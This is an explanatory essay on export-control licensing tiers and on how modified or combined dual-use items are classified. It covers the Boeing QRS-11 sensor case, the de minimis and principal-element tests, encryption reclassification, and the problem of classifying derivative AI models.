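# Export-control licensing tiers and the classification of modified or combined dual-use items, including AI models

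## How export licensing sorts items, and what changes when an item is modified or combined

Export licensing requires exporters to get government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. Much of it concerns dual-use items, which have both civilian uses and military or other harmful ones. For example, a corrosion-resistant pump can serve a fertiliser plant or a nerve-agent plant. Governments sort these items into numbered categories on a control list, which covers items that may need an export licence. An item's place on the list, its destination and its user determine its licensing tier, a level of restriction ranging from free export to presumed refusal.

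In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS, the EAR cover purely civilian items as well as dual-use ones, along with some military items that the stricter arms-export rules leave out.

A classification describes an item as it was when classified. If the owner later rebuilds it, adds parts or connects it to other things, the old tier may no longer fit.

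### From an item to a licence decision

According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's obligations depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons programme. Classification determines only the first.

The US list has ten categories, numbered from 0 (nuclear materials and miscellaneous) to 9 (aerospace and propulsion). Each category has the same five groups: equipment, production and test equipment, materials, software, and technology, which here means technical knowledge. Every entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics, the A stands for equipment, and the first 0 shows that national security is the leading reason for control. Other reasons include missile technology, nuclear non-proliferation,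 chemical and biological weapons, and anti-terrorism, and an item can be controlled for more than one reason.

BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* uses an invented entry, 2A000, to show how an exporter would classify a $10,000 item bound for Chad. The item fits paragraph a of the entry, which is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The nuclear reason applies only to paragraph b. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, a table with a row for each country and columns for the reasons for control. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but none in the anti-terrorism column, and one X is enough to require a licence. A licence exception, which is a standing permission to ship under set conditions, may remove that requirement. One exception in the sample entry is limited to $5,000, so it doesn't cover this shipment. Another is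 available if the shipment meets its conditions. If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS decides under a policy that may favour approval, presume refusal or favour neither outcome.

An item that falls under the EAR but matches no entry belongs to the residual class EAR99. BIS's *Classify your item* advises that these items need no licence in most situations. BIS can place a new item in a temporary series of entries while it decides where the item belongs. Most publicly available software falls outside the EAR, with exceptions for some encryption software and for software used to produce firearms.

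Even an EAR99 item can need a licence because of an end-use control, which depends on the item's use or user rather than its classification. BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* describes several. The Entity List names organisations that the US government reasonably believes are involved in, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities against its security or foreign policy interests. An exporter who knows that an item will be used to make chemical or biological weapons needs a licence for any destination. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, which notifies it that it now needs a licence for specified exports.

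The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports in *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* that the brush-maker Coastal sold polyvinyl alcohol brushes that were EAR99 items. Shipping them to two of its customers still broke the law because those customers were Chinese chip companies on the Entity List. According to KPMG (2026), Coastal admitted 18 violations on sales of about $400,000, and BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty, which it suspended for a one-year probation.

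### Who classifies, and what a wrong answer costs

The system relies on the exporter to classify an item first, because the exporter usually knows the item best, though it also wants the sale. The exporter can ask the manufacturer for the ECCN, work it out from the list, or ask BIS, which must answer. A request to BIS normally covers at most six items and must include technical specifications and either the exporter's recommended classification or an explanation of why it could not reach one. The exporter remains responsible for the classification, and a mistake does not remove the need for a licence.

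A dangerous item placed in too low a tier may reach someone who should not have it, and the exporter risks a penalty. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of $374,474 (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*) and twice the value of the transaction. For large machines, the second limit matters far more. In February 2026, Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments worth about $126 million, the most the statute allowed (BIS, 2026). Under the fixed limit, the maximum for the 56 alleged violations would have been about $21 million.

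That dispute, which Applied Materials settled for $252.5 million, was about whether finishing an item abroad changes its legal status. The company partly built ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon wafers, in the United States. It sent them to South Korea for assembly and testing, and then to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which was on the Entity List. The company argued that the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products. BIS replied that they were still American because production began in the United States and the work abroad added few or no foreign parts, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$252 million penalty highlights consequences of misunderstanding regulations* (2026) quotes the settlement text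 as saying that substantial transformation is a customs concept that appears nowhere in the EAR. Applied Materials (2026) called the episode a misunderstanding of the regulations, whereas BIS cited evidence of deliberate evasion.

The harm from assigning an item too high a tier is harder to see. The exporter applies for a licence it did not need, waits, and may lose the order to a foreign rival. Agency staff spend time on a harmless shipment, and each additional X on the Country Chart that applies to a transaction brings another licensing review. Customers go without a useful product. BIS catches some of these errors, since it can return an application when a licence exception already covers the export. Others probably go unnoticed, because a lost sale leaves no violation to investigate.

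### Modification and combination

Modifying an item and combining items raise separate problems. A modified item may gain or lose capability, while a combination may do something that none of its parts could do alone.

Performance is central to how US rules classify modified parts. Many entries cover parts "specially designed" for a listed product. A part can escape such an entry if it matches the function, performance, form (shape and material) and fit (how it connects to other things) of a part used in an unlisted product that is or was in production. A part still counts as in production after a change that improves its reliability or cost, but a new version with different basic performance counts as in development until it enters production itself. If only the form or fit has changed, and only slightly, the exporter can ask the government to treat the change as insignificant, which the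 Departments of Commerce, State and Defense must all agree to. This case-by-case approach suits parts whose new versions appear slowly.

The standard for loss of capability can be strict. Under BIS's *Interpretations*, military equipment other than cartridge and shell cases becomes scrap, and leaves the munitions rules, only if mangling, crushing or cutting has made it useless "beyond the possibility of restoration". Switching a weapon off, or removing a part that the buyer could replace, would not meet that test.

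Combining items can remove a control or create one. A bearing shipped as a spare falls under its own entry, 2A001. Once a manufacturer has built it into a machine, it "loses its identity as a bearing", and the exporter classifies the machine instead. For component parts in general, BIS lets the machine's licence cover them only if they are normal parts of such a machine or were not installed to evade a licence. Combination can create a control when a computer is used to control machine tools. The computer may need no licence by itself, and the add-on boards that direct the tool's motion may fall outside the entry for such boards, but together they can form a numerical control unit, which is on the control list. For other products, control depends on how much controlled content a foreign-made item contains (the de minimis rule) or on whether a controlled part keeps its status inside a larger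 product (a see-through rule).

### Four ways of classifying a changed item

Classification by origin assigns a changed item to a tier based on what it came from. For example, US-origin technology keeps its origin when engineers abroad redraw it or mix it with other technology, although the de minimis rule can exempt the result. This method requires a reliable record of each item's origin. It also ignores the effect of the change, so a harmless item derived from a dangerous one stays in the dangerous item's tier, while an equally dangerous item with a different origin escapes control.

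Classification by threshold depends on a measured quantity. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production technologies A, B and C together reach only 399 MHz, but adding D and E lets a manufacturer reach 400. BIS then treats D and E as the controlled technology because they are "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the threshold. The entry on AI model weights that BIS published in January 2025 also relies partly on a measured quantity, the amount of computation used in training. Thresholds are easy to apply when everyone can measure the quantity, but they fail when it no longer tracks the harm it stands for. They also give manufacturers a reason to design products that fall just below the limit.

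Classification by function depends on what an item does when tested. A car repaired after a crash may return to the road if its brakes, lights and steering pass inspection, whoever did the repair. Export controls classify numerical control units by their functional characteristics, regardless of architecture. Function comes closest to what a licensing authority wants to know, but a test covers only the conditions the tester thought to try.

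US rules sometimes classify an item by its design history rather than its measured performance. For example, a US government test may show that a chip from an ordinary commercial process withstands the radiation levels specified in a stricter entry. The chip keeps its lower classification if no one designed it or certified it commercially to meet those levels, and the maker's own testing stayed within standard commercial methods.

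Classification by presumption puts an item in the higher tier until someone shows that it belongs in a lower one. Some exemptions from "specially designed" work this way. An exporter who says that a part was developed for general use must produce documents from the time of its development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts. Without them, the part stays under control. Mistakes are therefore more likely to make controls too strict than too loose. The burden on honest exporters depends on whether they can obtain the proof at a reasonable cost.

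### How AI models change

A working AI model consists of its architecture, which is the plan of calculations it runs, and its weights, which are the numbers learned in training that those calculations use. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, for example 10^26. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A derivative is any model or system that someone makes by changing an existing model, training on its outputs or combining it with others. The existing model is called the parent model.

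Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, is the most straightforward modification. It can improve a model's ability in chemistry or French, and it can also weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision. This usually makes the model slightly less accurate, but it runs on less hardware, so more people can use it. Developers also add or remove safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving harmful help it is capable of giving. A safeguard changes what a user can get from the model, but the underlying ability may remain. Under the standard that applies to scrapped weapons, a model would not count as disarmed if a user could remove its safeguards.

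Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, for instance by averaging them. A developer can also connect a model to tools, such as a search engine, a program that runs code or laboratory software, without changing its weights. Several models can work together, with one planning a task and others carrying out the steps. In these arrangements, a review of each model in isolation could miss capabilities that belong to the whole system.

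Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, fits neither description neatly. The new model can gain much of the original model's capability without containing any of its weights. To trace the new model's origin, a licensor would need to know what training data was used, and inspecting the finished file might not reveal that.

All these changes cost less than comparable work on a machine. Producing a hundred modified aircraft engines takes metal, tools and skilled labour for each one, whereas a model modified once can be copied a hundred times for almost nothing, with the change in every copy. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computation that produced the parent model. Undoing a change can be easier still, because the earlier file may survive elsewhere. Exact copies help a licensor because a test of one holds for all the others under the same conditions,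 until somebody alters one. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can alter it without telling the developer, and a procedure that normally takes six items per request would have trouble keeping up with the altered versions.

The central question is under what conditions a licensor could reliably place such derivatives in the right tier. The licensor may be a government agency that decides whether weights can leave the country, or a developer that gives the public one level of access and vetted customers another. A government can compel disclosure and punish evasion, but it often has to learn about a model from its developer. A developer knows its own model and can monitor how customers use it on the developer's servers, but it can't monitor use once the weights are on someone else's machine.

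## A controlled part inside a larger product: aircraft sensors and the US incorporation rules

A military part, unlike a bearing, keeps its classification when a manufacturer builds it into a machine. The State Department licenses exports of articles on the US Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under section 120.11, a listed article stays under control after someone builds it into an unlisted product. Exporters call this the see-through rule, because the licensing officer looks through the product to the part inside. According to Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?*, the larger article itself comes under the ITAR. The practical result is the same either way, since nobody can ship the product without the part.

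Without such a rule, a company could avoid the controls on a missile seeker by attaching it to an uncontrolled product and exporting the two together. The rule causes problems when the part is tiny, the product is expensive and the buyer clearly wants the product rather than the part.

### The QRS-11 in Boeing's airliners

The QRS-11 is a quartz sensor that measures how fast an object is turning. It weighs two ounces, is an inch across and sold for less than $2,000, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006). On Boeing jets, one instrument box used three of them to track movement in three dimensions, according to an AP report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *BOING! State Department May Hit Boeing for 47 LARGE* (2005). The box was part of the backup system that shows pilots an artificial horizon.

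FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners* reports that the sensor's maker, a unit of the Californian company BEI Technologies, developed the technology for commercial uses before military customers adopted it. One military use was in the guidance system of the Maverick missile. In 1993 the State Department determined that the sensor had "significant military utility", so exports needed a State licence.

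Under the see-through rule, every airliner with a QRS-11 in its standby instrument then needed a munitions export license too. The situation was worse for Chinese airlines because US law barred munitions exports to China unless the president waived the ban.

Boeing argued that an airliner is a civil product and falls under the Commerce Department's rules. Its lawyers advised that the State Department "did not have jurisdiction", and the company kept shipping after the State Department told it to stop. The charges covered 94 jets that Boeing sent abroad between 2000 and 2003, 19 of them to China. (FlightGlobal, relying on press accounts of an earlier draft, gives 96 aircraft and 27 spare units.) The charges also included false statements and misrepresentation.

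The dispute peaked in the autumn of 2003 over 737s for China Southern Airlines. President Bush signed a last-minute waiver after Boeing's chief executive asked for one. Henry Hyde and Tom Lantos, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House International Relations Committee, argued that the waiver lifted only the ban, that Boeing still needed a State licence, and that China still had to promise not to divert the sensors to military use. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2004) that the department had approved the transfer only orally, while Hurricane Isabel was disrupting government work.

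It is hard to say how much danger the sensors in those jets posed. Boeing argued that an enemy had easier ways to get one than buying a $60 million jet and taking it apart. Defense Department officials thought China could copy the sensor for its own missiles, or learn enough about American guidance systems to counter them. The State Department official conceded that China might "harvest" sensors from the jets, but cited a Pentagon finding that 70% of attempts would fail and ruin the chip.

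Even with a 30% chance of success per attempt, someone who opens a box of three has about a 66% chance of getting at least one working sensor (1 − 0.7³), if the attempts are independent. Nineteen jets with one box each would yield about 17 working sensors. An engineer who only wants to study the design may not need a working one. Still, 17 sensors would not equip a large arsenal, and the official said that newer American missiles used more advanced versions.

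In a consent agreement of 28 March 2006, Boeing agreed to pay $15 million, out of a maximum of $43 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Fined Over Export of Products With Military Uses* ranked this among the largest penalties under the arms-export statute. Boeing acknowledged the State Department's authority to decide which technologies count as defence items, and it accepted an independent compliance officer for two years. Under the agreement, Boeing "neither admits nor denies" the allegations, wording that Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kid Gloves* (2006) quotes disapprovingly.

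In a related case, two suppliers, Goodrich and L-3 Communications, agreed to a $7 million settlement. The State Department alleged that they had left material facts out of a request for a classification ruling on a product containing the sensor, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich, and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS 11 Penalties* (2006). A licensor that classifies a combined product from the applicant's description needs that description to be complete.

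### Rewriting the rule around one sensor

By the time Boeing paid, the government had largely adopted Boeing's view of how such aircraft should be classified. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2004), effective 7 January 2004, took a quartz rate sensor off the Munitions List if the exporter had already built it into a standby instrument for civil aircraft or was sending it abroad solely to be built into one. The exporter also needed written confirmation for the specific sensor.

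The department would agree only if the sensor was an integral part of the instrument and important for flying safely. It would then weigh how easily someone could extract the sensor undamaged and put it to a significant military use, how much harm a few diverted sensors could do, and what controls the Commerce Department would apply to the instrument. The notice does not mention the price of the sensor or its share of the aircraft's value. The official who spoke to The Washington Times said the Pentagon opposed the change.

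Commerce's half of the arrangement followed on 9 February, in BIS's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004). It applied to a single version of the sensor, which now had several possible classifications:

| What the exporter ships | Licensing agency | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor alone, for any other use | State | Munitions licence |
| The sensor alone, solely for fitting into a foreign-made standby instrument | Commerce | Licence for every destination except Canada |
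| A standby instrument or civil aircraft containing the sensor | Commerce | Anti-terrorism control, which affects few countries |
| Technology for developing or producing the sensor | State | Munitions licence |

BIS also ruled that foreign-made instruments and aircraft containing the sensor would stay under US rules no matter how little American content they had. An Airbus with the sensor in its standby instrument was therefore still subject to the EAR, although that entry required no licence for most destinations.

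This arrangement puts the strictest controls where diversion is easiest. A sensor exported on its own needs a licence for almost every destination, while one installed in an airliner can be exported fairly freely. The know-how for making the sensors has remained on the Munitions List.

The exemption was too narrow for manufacturers, who soon wanted the sensor in primary instruments as well as standby ones. Each new use in the cockpit required amendments from both the State Department and Commerce. State's *Amendment of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2007) allowed primary instruments from 7 June 2007, but Commerce had not yet changed its own entry. Export Law Blog's *DDTC Still Can’t Find Its Way With Inertial Navigational Chips* argued that the exemption could not work until it did. Commerce made the change on 7 November, when BIS's *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11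 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007) covered primary instruments and added a second version of the sensor for automatic flight controls.

In 2008 the State Department adopted broader criteria for aircraft parts. A part falls under Commerce's rules if it is standard equipment, is covered by a civil aircraft's type certificate and is an integral part of that aircraft. For parts designated on the Munitions List as significant military equipment, as the QRS-11 was, the department reserved the decision in nearly all cases, according to the text in Avionics News (2008). BIS (2016) revised its controls on certain quartz rate sensors again, effective 31 December 2016, so the 2004 and 2007 provisions are best read as history.

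### The de minimis rule

Most controlled parts are on Commerce's list rather than the Munitions List. When a foreign manufacturer builds them into its own product, the de minimis rule in section 734.4 of the EAR determines whether US law still applies to that product. The rule covers only foreign-made goods, so a jet built in Seattle is a US product regardless of what its parts are worth.

For most destinations, a foreign product is not subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up no more than 25% of its value. The limit is 10% for embargoed countries and those the United States lists as supporters of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea. Certain combinations of content, product and destination have no allowance. For example, a foreign product bound for a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, is subject to the EAR if it contains any parts from the "600 series", the military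 entries on Commerce's list.

The calculation divides the fair market value of the controlled US content by the fair market value of the finished product. A US part counts as controlled only if it would itself need a licence for the destination, so the same machine's share of controlled content can be high for one country and zero for another.

Suppose a German machine sells for $100,000 and contains $20,000 of controlled US content. Its share is 20%, so the maker can ship it to most countries without regard to the EAR, though not to Iran. The maker then replaces one American part with a dearer one, and the controlled content rises to $26,000. What follows depends on the price of the machine:

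| Version of the machine | Controlled US content | Price | Share | 25% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $20,000 | $100,000 | 20% | Free | Caught |
| Dearer part, same price | $26,000 | $100,000 | 26% | Caught | Caught |
| Dearer part, buyer pays the extra $6,000 | $26,000 | $106,000 | 24.5% | Free | Caught |
| One $2,000 sensor as the only controlled content | $2,000 | $100,000 | 2% | Free | Free |

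The second and third machines are physically identical. The modified machine is back within the 25% limit at any market price of $104,000 or more. The last machine passes the test most easily unless its sensor falls under one of the zero levels, even though it might hold the one component that a missile builder wants. The test measures value, which reflects danger only when the dangerous parts are expensive.

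A product over the limit becomes subject to the EAR, and the seller then has to run the usual checks on the whole product to determine whether it needs a licence. Most of those checks, including the Entity List, don't apply to a product under the limit unless another rule covers it, such as the one for foreign products made directly with US technology.

The test still has advantages. A manufacturer can apply it with invoices and a price list, and will usually get the same answer as BIS. Neither has to judge what a hostile engineer could do with the parts.

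If the QRS-11 had been an ordinary Commerce item, the rule would have exempted a foreign jet containing it. Three sensors at $2,000 each make up 0.01% of the value of a $60 million jet, far below the 25% limit. BIS avoided this result by setting the limit at zero for foreign aircraft with the sensor.

### When a part counts as "specially designed"

Anyone adding up controlled content first needs to know which parts are controlled. Some entries name a part or give a measurable property. Many others rely on the words "specially designed", which section 772.1 of the EAR defines in two stages. The first stage covers a broad set of items, and the second excludes some of them.

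An item is in the net if, as a result of its development, it has properties peculiarly responsible for reaching the performance or function that the entry describes. A part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software is also in the net if it is for use in or with any listed product. Read alone, that would cover the washers in a fighter jet. The definition then releases a part, though never a complete machine, if any one of these conditions holds:

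1. The government has formally ruled that the part is EAR99 or belongs in an entry that does not use the words "specially designed".
2. The part is a fastener, washer, spring, wire or one of a few other simple things.
3. It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as a part used in a product that is or was in production and is either unlisted or under anti-terrorism controls only.
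4. Its developers knew that it would serve both listed products and products of that less restricted kind.
5. They developed it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
6. They developed it only for products that are EAR99 or under anti-terrorism controls only.

Suppose a firm designs a valve for one listed machine. The valve is controlled because it is for use in a listed product, and no condition releases it because the firm's design papers mention no other customer. Three years later, a maker of bottling equipment adopts the same valve and puts its unlisted machine into production. The third condition now releases the valve, although nobody has altered it. The firm then raises the valve's pressure rating to suit the next model of the listed machine. The new version is controlled because it no longer matches the valve in the bottling line.

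The definition therefore handles modification better than the de minimis rule, since a part can lose its release if its performance really changes. It is still an indirect test of danger. Conditions 4 to 6 require documents from the time of development, so two identical valves from different firms can fall into different tiers if one firm kept better records.

Commercial origins alone would not have freed the QRS-11 from ITAR control either. The ITAR now has a similar definition of "specially designed", but it matters only where an entry uses those words. An entry that names a sensor or describes it by its performance applies regardless of who the first customers were.

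### The principal-element test

The European Union takes another approach. Its control list draws on lists agreed in supplier groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use items. Under the general notes to the EU list, an exporter cannot avoid a control by putting the controlled component inside an uncontrolled product. The product needs a licence if the component both is its "principal element" and "can feasibly be removed or used for other purposes". To decide whether a component is the principal element, the authority weighs its quantity and value, the technological know-how involved, and any other special circumstances.

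The notes give no percentage. In the German machine, the $26,000 value of the controlled parts would matter, but the answer could depend on whether they were the technically inventive part of the design or just expensive. A controlled laser in a cheap housing would almost certainly be the principal element, so the housing would not exempt it from control. Three rotation sensors in an airliner would almost certainly not be the principal element, whatever their military value.

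The condition about removal resembles the State Department's question in 2004 about whether the QRS-11 could be extracted undamaged. The State Department, however, could refuse to release an instrument from its controls because a few diverted sensors would be dangerous. Under the EU test, an easily removed component in an otherwise uncontrolled product is not controlled unless it is also the principal element. The authority can interpret "special circumstances" broadly enough to cover an unusual case, but this makes decisions less predictable, since two national authorities may assess the same machine differently.

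An EU authority uses the principal-element test when a product leaves the EU, while the US de minimis rule applies to other countries' exports that contain American parts. Foreign manufacturers resent the US rule for that reason.

### Designing out American parts

Exporters' main complaint about see-through rules is that they drive customers away. A foreign manufacturer that uses one listed American part in a product may need US government permission for every later sale of that product. Export Law Blog called the QRS-11 a prime example of "ITAR creep" because a $2,000 part could bring the sale of an aircraft worth $100 million or more under ITAR control. It also noted that similar sensors were appearing in cars. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) warned that companies may buy ITAR-controlled components without knowing it.

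Such a manufacturer is safest buying the part from a non-US supplier. In the 2000s the European company Thales Alenia Space marketed a satellite as "ITAR-free", meaning it had no American parts on the US munitions list, so Chinese rockets could launch it. When a manufacturer avoids American parts this way, the American supplier loses the sale and the US government loses its say over the satellite.

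A de minimis limit weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because a manufacturer close to 25% still has a reason to replace American parts until it is comfortably below the threshold.

Defenders of strict rules reply that value tests let dangerous parts through, and that civil products are a good source of such parts. In a letter to the French aerospace company Safran, the House China Select Committee (2026) wrote that civil engines, flight management systems, cockpit displays and weather radar "can be easily repurposed for military use". A buyer who wants only one of these items may be willing to buy the whole aircraft to get it.

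Which side is right about a given part depends largely on whether a foreign supplier makes an equivalent. A see-through rule costs American companies sales and denies an adversary little if an equivalent is available abroad, but it remains effective if customers have no alternative to accepting the licence. The answer can change within a few years, because demand for ITAR-free products gives foreign suppliers a reason to develop equivalents.

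BIS does not rely on value where it thinks a small amount of content could do serious harm. The QRS-11 has a zero limit, and a 2026 rule removes de minimis relief for chips in certain data centres. Each exception requires officials to know in advance which part is dangerous.

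## Encryption software: classification by function and reclassification after a change

US rules classify encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, mainly by what its cryptography does and what the product is for. They also specify which changes require the exporter to go back to BIS. The rules take this approach because two tests that work for an aircraft sensor, its price and whether it can be removed from its housing undamaged, do not help much with encryption software. A good encryption program may be free, anyone can copy it, and its developers may change it every week.

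### From the Munitions List to self-classification

Until 1996 the United States kept strong encryption on the Munitions List. A presidential order of 15 November that year moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List, according to an archived edition of BIS's *Commerce Control List*. BIS's *Encryption items* still gives the order's reasoning, which is that the government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", regardless of what a reader might learn from the code.

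Later rules mostly removed reviews. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) issued *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*, which released mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits after a review and made some allowance for open-source code. (A longer key gives an eavesdropper more possible keys to try.) A rule in the Federal Register (2002) extended mass-market treatment to products with longer keys after a 30-day review. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced the review with self-classification for most products. According to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021), BIS dropped the review for more retail items in March 2021, along with most advance notices for published source code.

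### What the entries cover

Entry 5A002 covers equipment that encrypts data, and 5D002 covers the equivalent software. According to BIS's *Flowchart 1* (2017), a product can fall under either entry only if it uses cryptography to keep data secret and its key is longer than 56 bits. The 56-bit threshold is for symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data, and other methods have equivalent thresholds. Cryptography that only verifies a user's identity or enforces copy protection does not count.

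The product's primary function must also be information security, communications and networking, or computing, including data storage. BIS's *5A002 a.1-a.5* defines primary function as a product's "obvious or main purpose". A vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda is not covered, because its main purpose is selling drinks. The entries cover a general-purpose laptop but not a child's laptop that connects only to a literacy site, and a chat app but not an app that a garage and its customers use to discuss repairs.

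This test depends on purpose as well as capability. The chat app and the garage's app could contain identical encryption code, and a mechanic and a customer could use the garage's app to exchange private messages unrelated to cars. BIS accepts that possibility because it would otherwise have to license almost everything that connects to the internet.

The mass-market provision, Note 3 to this part of the list, then moves most consumer products to entries 5A992 and 5D992, which carry only anti-terrorism controls. Broadly, it covers products that anyone can buy at retail and install without much help, and whose cryptography the user can't easily change. Controls are therefore lighter for products that are easier to buy. Ease of purchase is a poor measure of danger, but a licence requirement would achieve little for a product that is widely available in app stores.

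### The levels of License Exception ENC

Products that stay in 5A002 or 5D002 need a licence for every destination except Canada. Most exporters avoid applying for one by using License Exception ENC, which has several levels. The table summarises these levels from section 740.17, published by BIS as *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*. "Favoured countries" are those on a list of mostly European allies that also includes Japan.

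| Level | Typical items | What the exporter files | Who may receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Items for a US company's foreign subsidiaries, or for in-house product development by private firms from favoured countries | Nothing | Those companies |
| (b)(1) | Most other products, such as a file-encryption program | Yearly self-classification report | Any user |
| (b)(2) | High-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code, code-breaking tools | Classification request, then sales reports twice a year | Depends on the item, with most limits on governments outside the favoured countries |
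| (b)(3) | Encryption chips and libraries, unpublished algorithms, digital forensics tools | Classification request, plus sales reports for forensics and similar tools | Any user |

No level covers embargoed countries or those that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism. An end-use control also bars exporters from using ENC for a code-breaking or network-attack tool if they know that someone will use it against a computer system without the owner's permission.

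At levels (b)(2) and (b)(3), the exporter describes the product to BIS and to a coordinator at the National Security Agency's headquarters at Fort Meade. If 30 days pass without an objection, the exporter may ship to the recipients that the level allows. BIS can pause the 30-day count when it needs more information. It can also ask technical questions long after the 30 days, and suspend the exporter's use of ENC for that product if the exporter does not answer within 14 days.

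At level (b)(1), the exporter classifies the product itself and can ship it immediately. It then reports the product to BIS in a spreadsheet due by 1 February of the following year, so BIS may not learn of a program first exported on 1 January until 13 months later. The exporter reports each product only once, and if it has nothing new to list, it sends an e-mail saying so. The report covers non-mass-market products and certain mass-market components, so it excludes ordinary phone apps.

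### Published source code

Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it. Once someone has published encryption source code, it is no longer subject to the EAR, even if a company charges royalties on products made with it. The compiled program is free too if its source code is public. The author has to notify BIS only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. That means proprietary or unpublished methods, including algorithms that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. An author who has given BIS the web address need not report later changes to the code at that address. (BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* mentions an e-mail notice without this limit, but the regulation has been narrower since 2021.)

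Mass-market software that a company gives away also leaves the EAR, though the company must first complete whatever classification steps apply.

The exemption does not cover a closed product built with published code. BIS treats the product as a new item, which the exporter must evaluate "as a whole".

### Which changes need a new request

Under section 740.17(d), the exporter of a product that needs a classification request must file a new one "if a change is made to the cryptographic functionality (e.g., algorithms)" or to any other technical characteristic that affects the product's eligibility for ENC. For example, a device that encrypts traffic between offices with a key longer than 80 bits counts as network infrastructure, a (b)(2) item, if it handles 250 megabits per second or more. Upgrading it from 200 to 300 megabits per second moves it to a stricter level, even though its cryptography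 is unchanged.

No new classification request is needed for a name change, for "the subsequent bundling, patches, upgrades or releases of a product", or for a change limited to "updates of encryption software components where the product is otherwise unchanged". This wording was still in force in BIS's *License Exceptions* as of 7 December 2025.

The two halves of the rule can conflict when an updated component adds a new algorithm. The safer reading is that a new algorithm needs a request even if it comes in a component update. Otherwise an exporter could avoid the requirement by delivering every change that way.

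For a product at level (b)(1), the exporter decides alone whether an altered version still belongs there.

### One toolkit, four changes

Suppose an American company sells a toolkit that other software firms use to encrypt files with a standard published algorithm and a 128-bit key. The company sells it under contract rather than at retail, so the mass-market provision does not apply. BIS has classified the toolkit at level (b)(3), as an encryption library.

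The company then fixes a bug that made the toolkit crash on large files. This is a patch, so the company can ship it without telling BIS. The same is probably true if the bug made the toolkit generate keys that were easy to guess. Fixing that bug could stop a capable agency from reading encrypted data that it could read before, but the algorithm and stated key length stay the same, so on paper the function has not changed.

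Next the company lengthens the key to 256 bits. Under a special provision, it can keep the old classification if it reports the change before exporting the new version. In the report, the company gives the original classification number and date and the new key length, and certifies that nothing else about the encryption has changed. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the total grows by a factor of 2^128. The legal effect is slight because nobody could search through all the 128-bit keys either. Going from 56 bits to 128 adds far fewer keys but takes a product across the entry's threshold, which is where extra length once made a difference to an eavesdropper.

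The third change adds an "open cryptographic interface", which lets customers plug in their own encryption without the company's help. This puts the toolkit at level (b)(2) and requires a new classification request. The company may ship to favoured countries as soon as it has filed the request. Everywhere else, every customer needs a licence, according to BIS's *When a license is required*. A software firm in Brazil that bought last year's version without a licence needs one for this year's, even if it never uses the interface. BIS restricts the toolkit because customers could add encryption that the company can't describe to BIS in advance.

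For the fourth change, go back to the toolkit without the interface and suppose that other firms build it into larger products. The result depends on the product:

- In a chat app for the general public, the main purpose is communication, so the app falls under 5D002. The mass-market provision then releases it, and the app ends up with lighter controls than the toolkit inside it.
- In the garage's app, the encryption only supports conversations about repairs. The app falls outside the encryption entries.
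- An exercise bike could use the toolkit for a side feature, such as letting riders exchange private files. 5A002 also covers a product whose cryptography serves a secondary function if the built-in software would be on the list by itself. The toolkit would be, so the bike needs a classification under 5A002. A bike with an ordinary mass-market web browser escapes because the browser alone would not be on the list.

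The provision that covers the bike is a see-through rule, but a milder one than the State Department applied to the QRS-11. It considers a product's components only when the encryption serves a secondary function, and it excludes mass-market components.

Under level (a), a foreign firm that builds the toolkit into its own product can export that product from abroad without a new request, provided that BIS has already classified and authorised the toolkit and "the cryptographic functionality has not been changed".

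### Why a written description is usually enough

Encryption cases are fairly easy to decide because engineers can say exactly what the encryption does. BIS's technical questionnaire asks the exporter to list every algorithm and key length, describe how the product generates and manages keys, and state whether it uses non-standard cryptography. The company's programmers know the answers because someone had to add each algorithm to the product.

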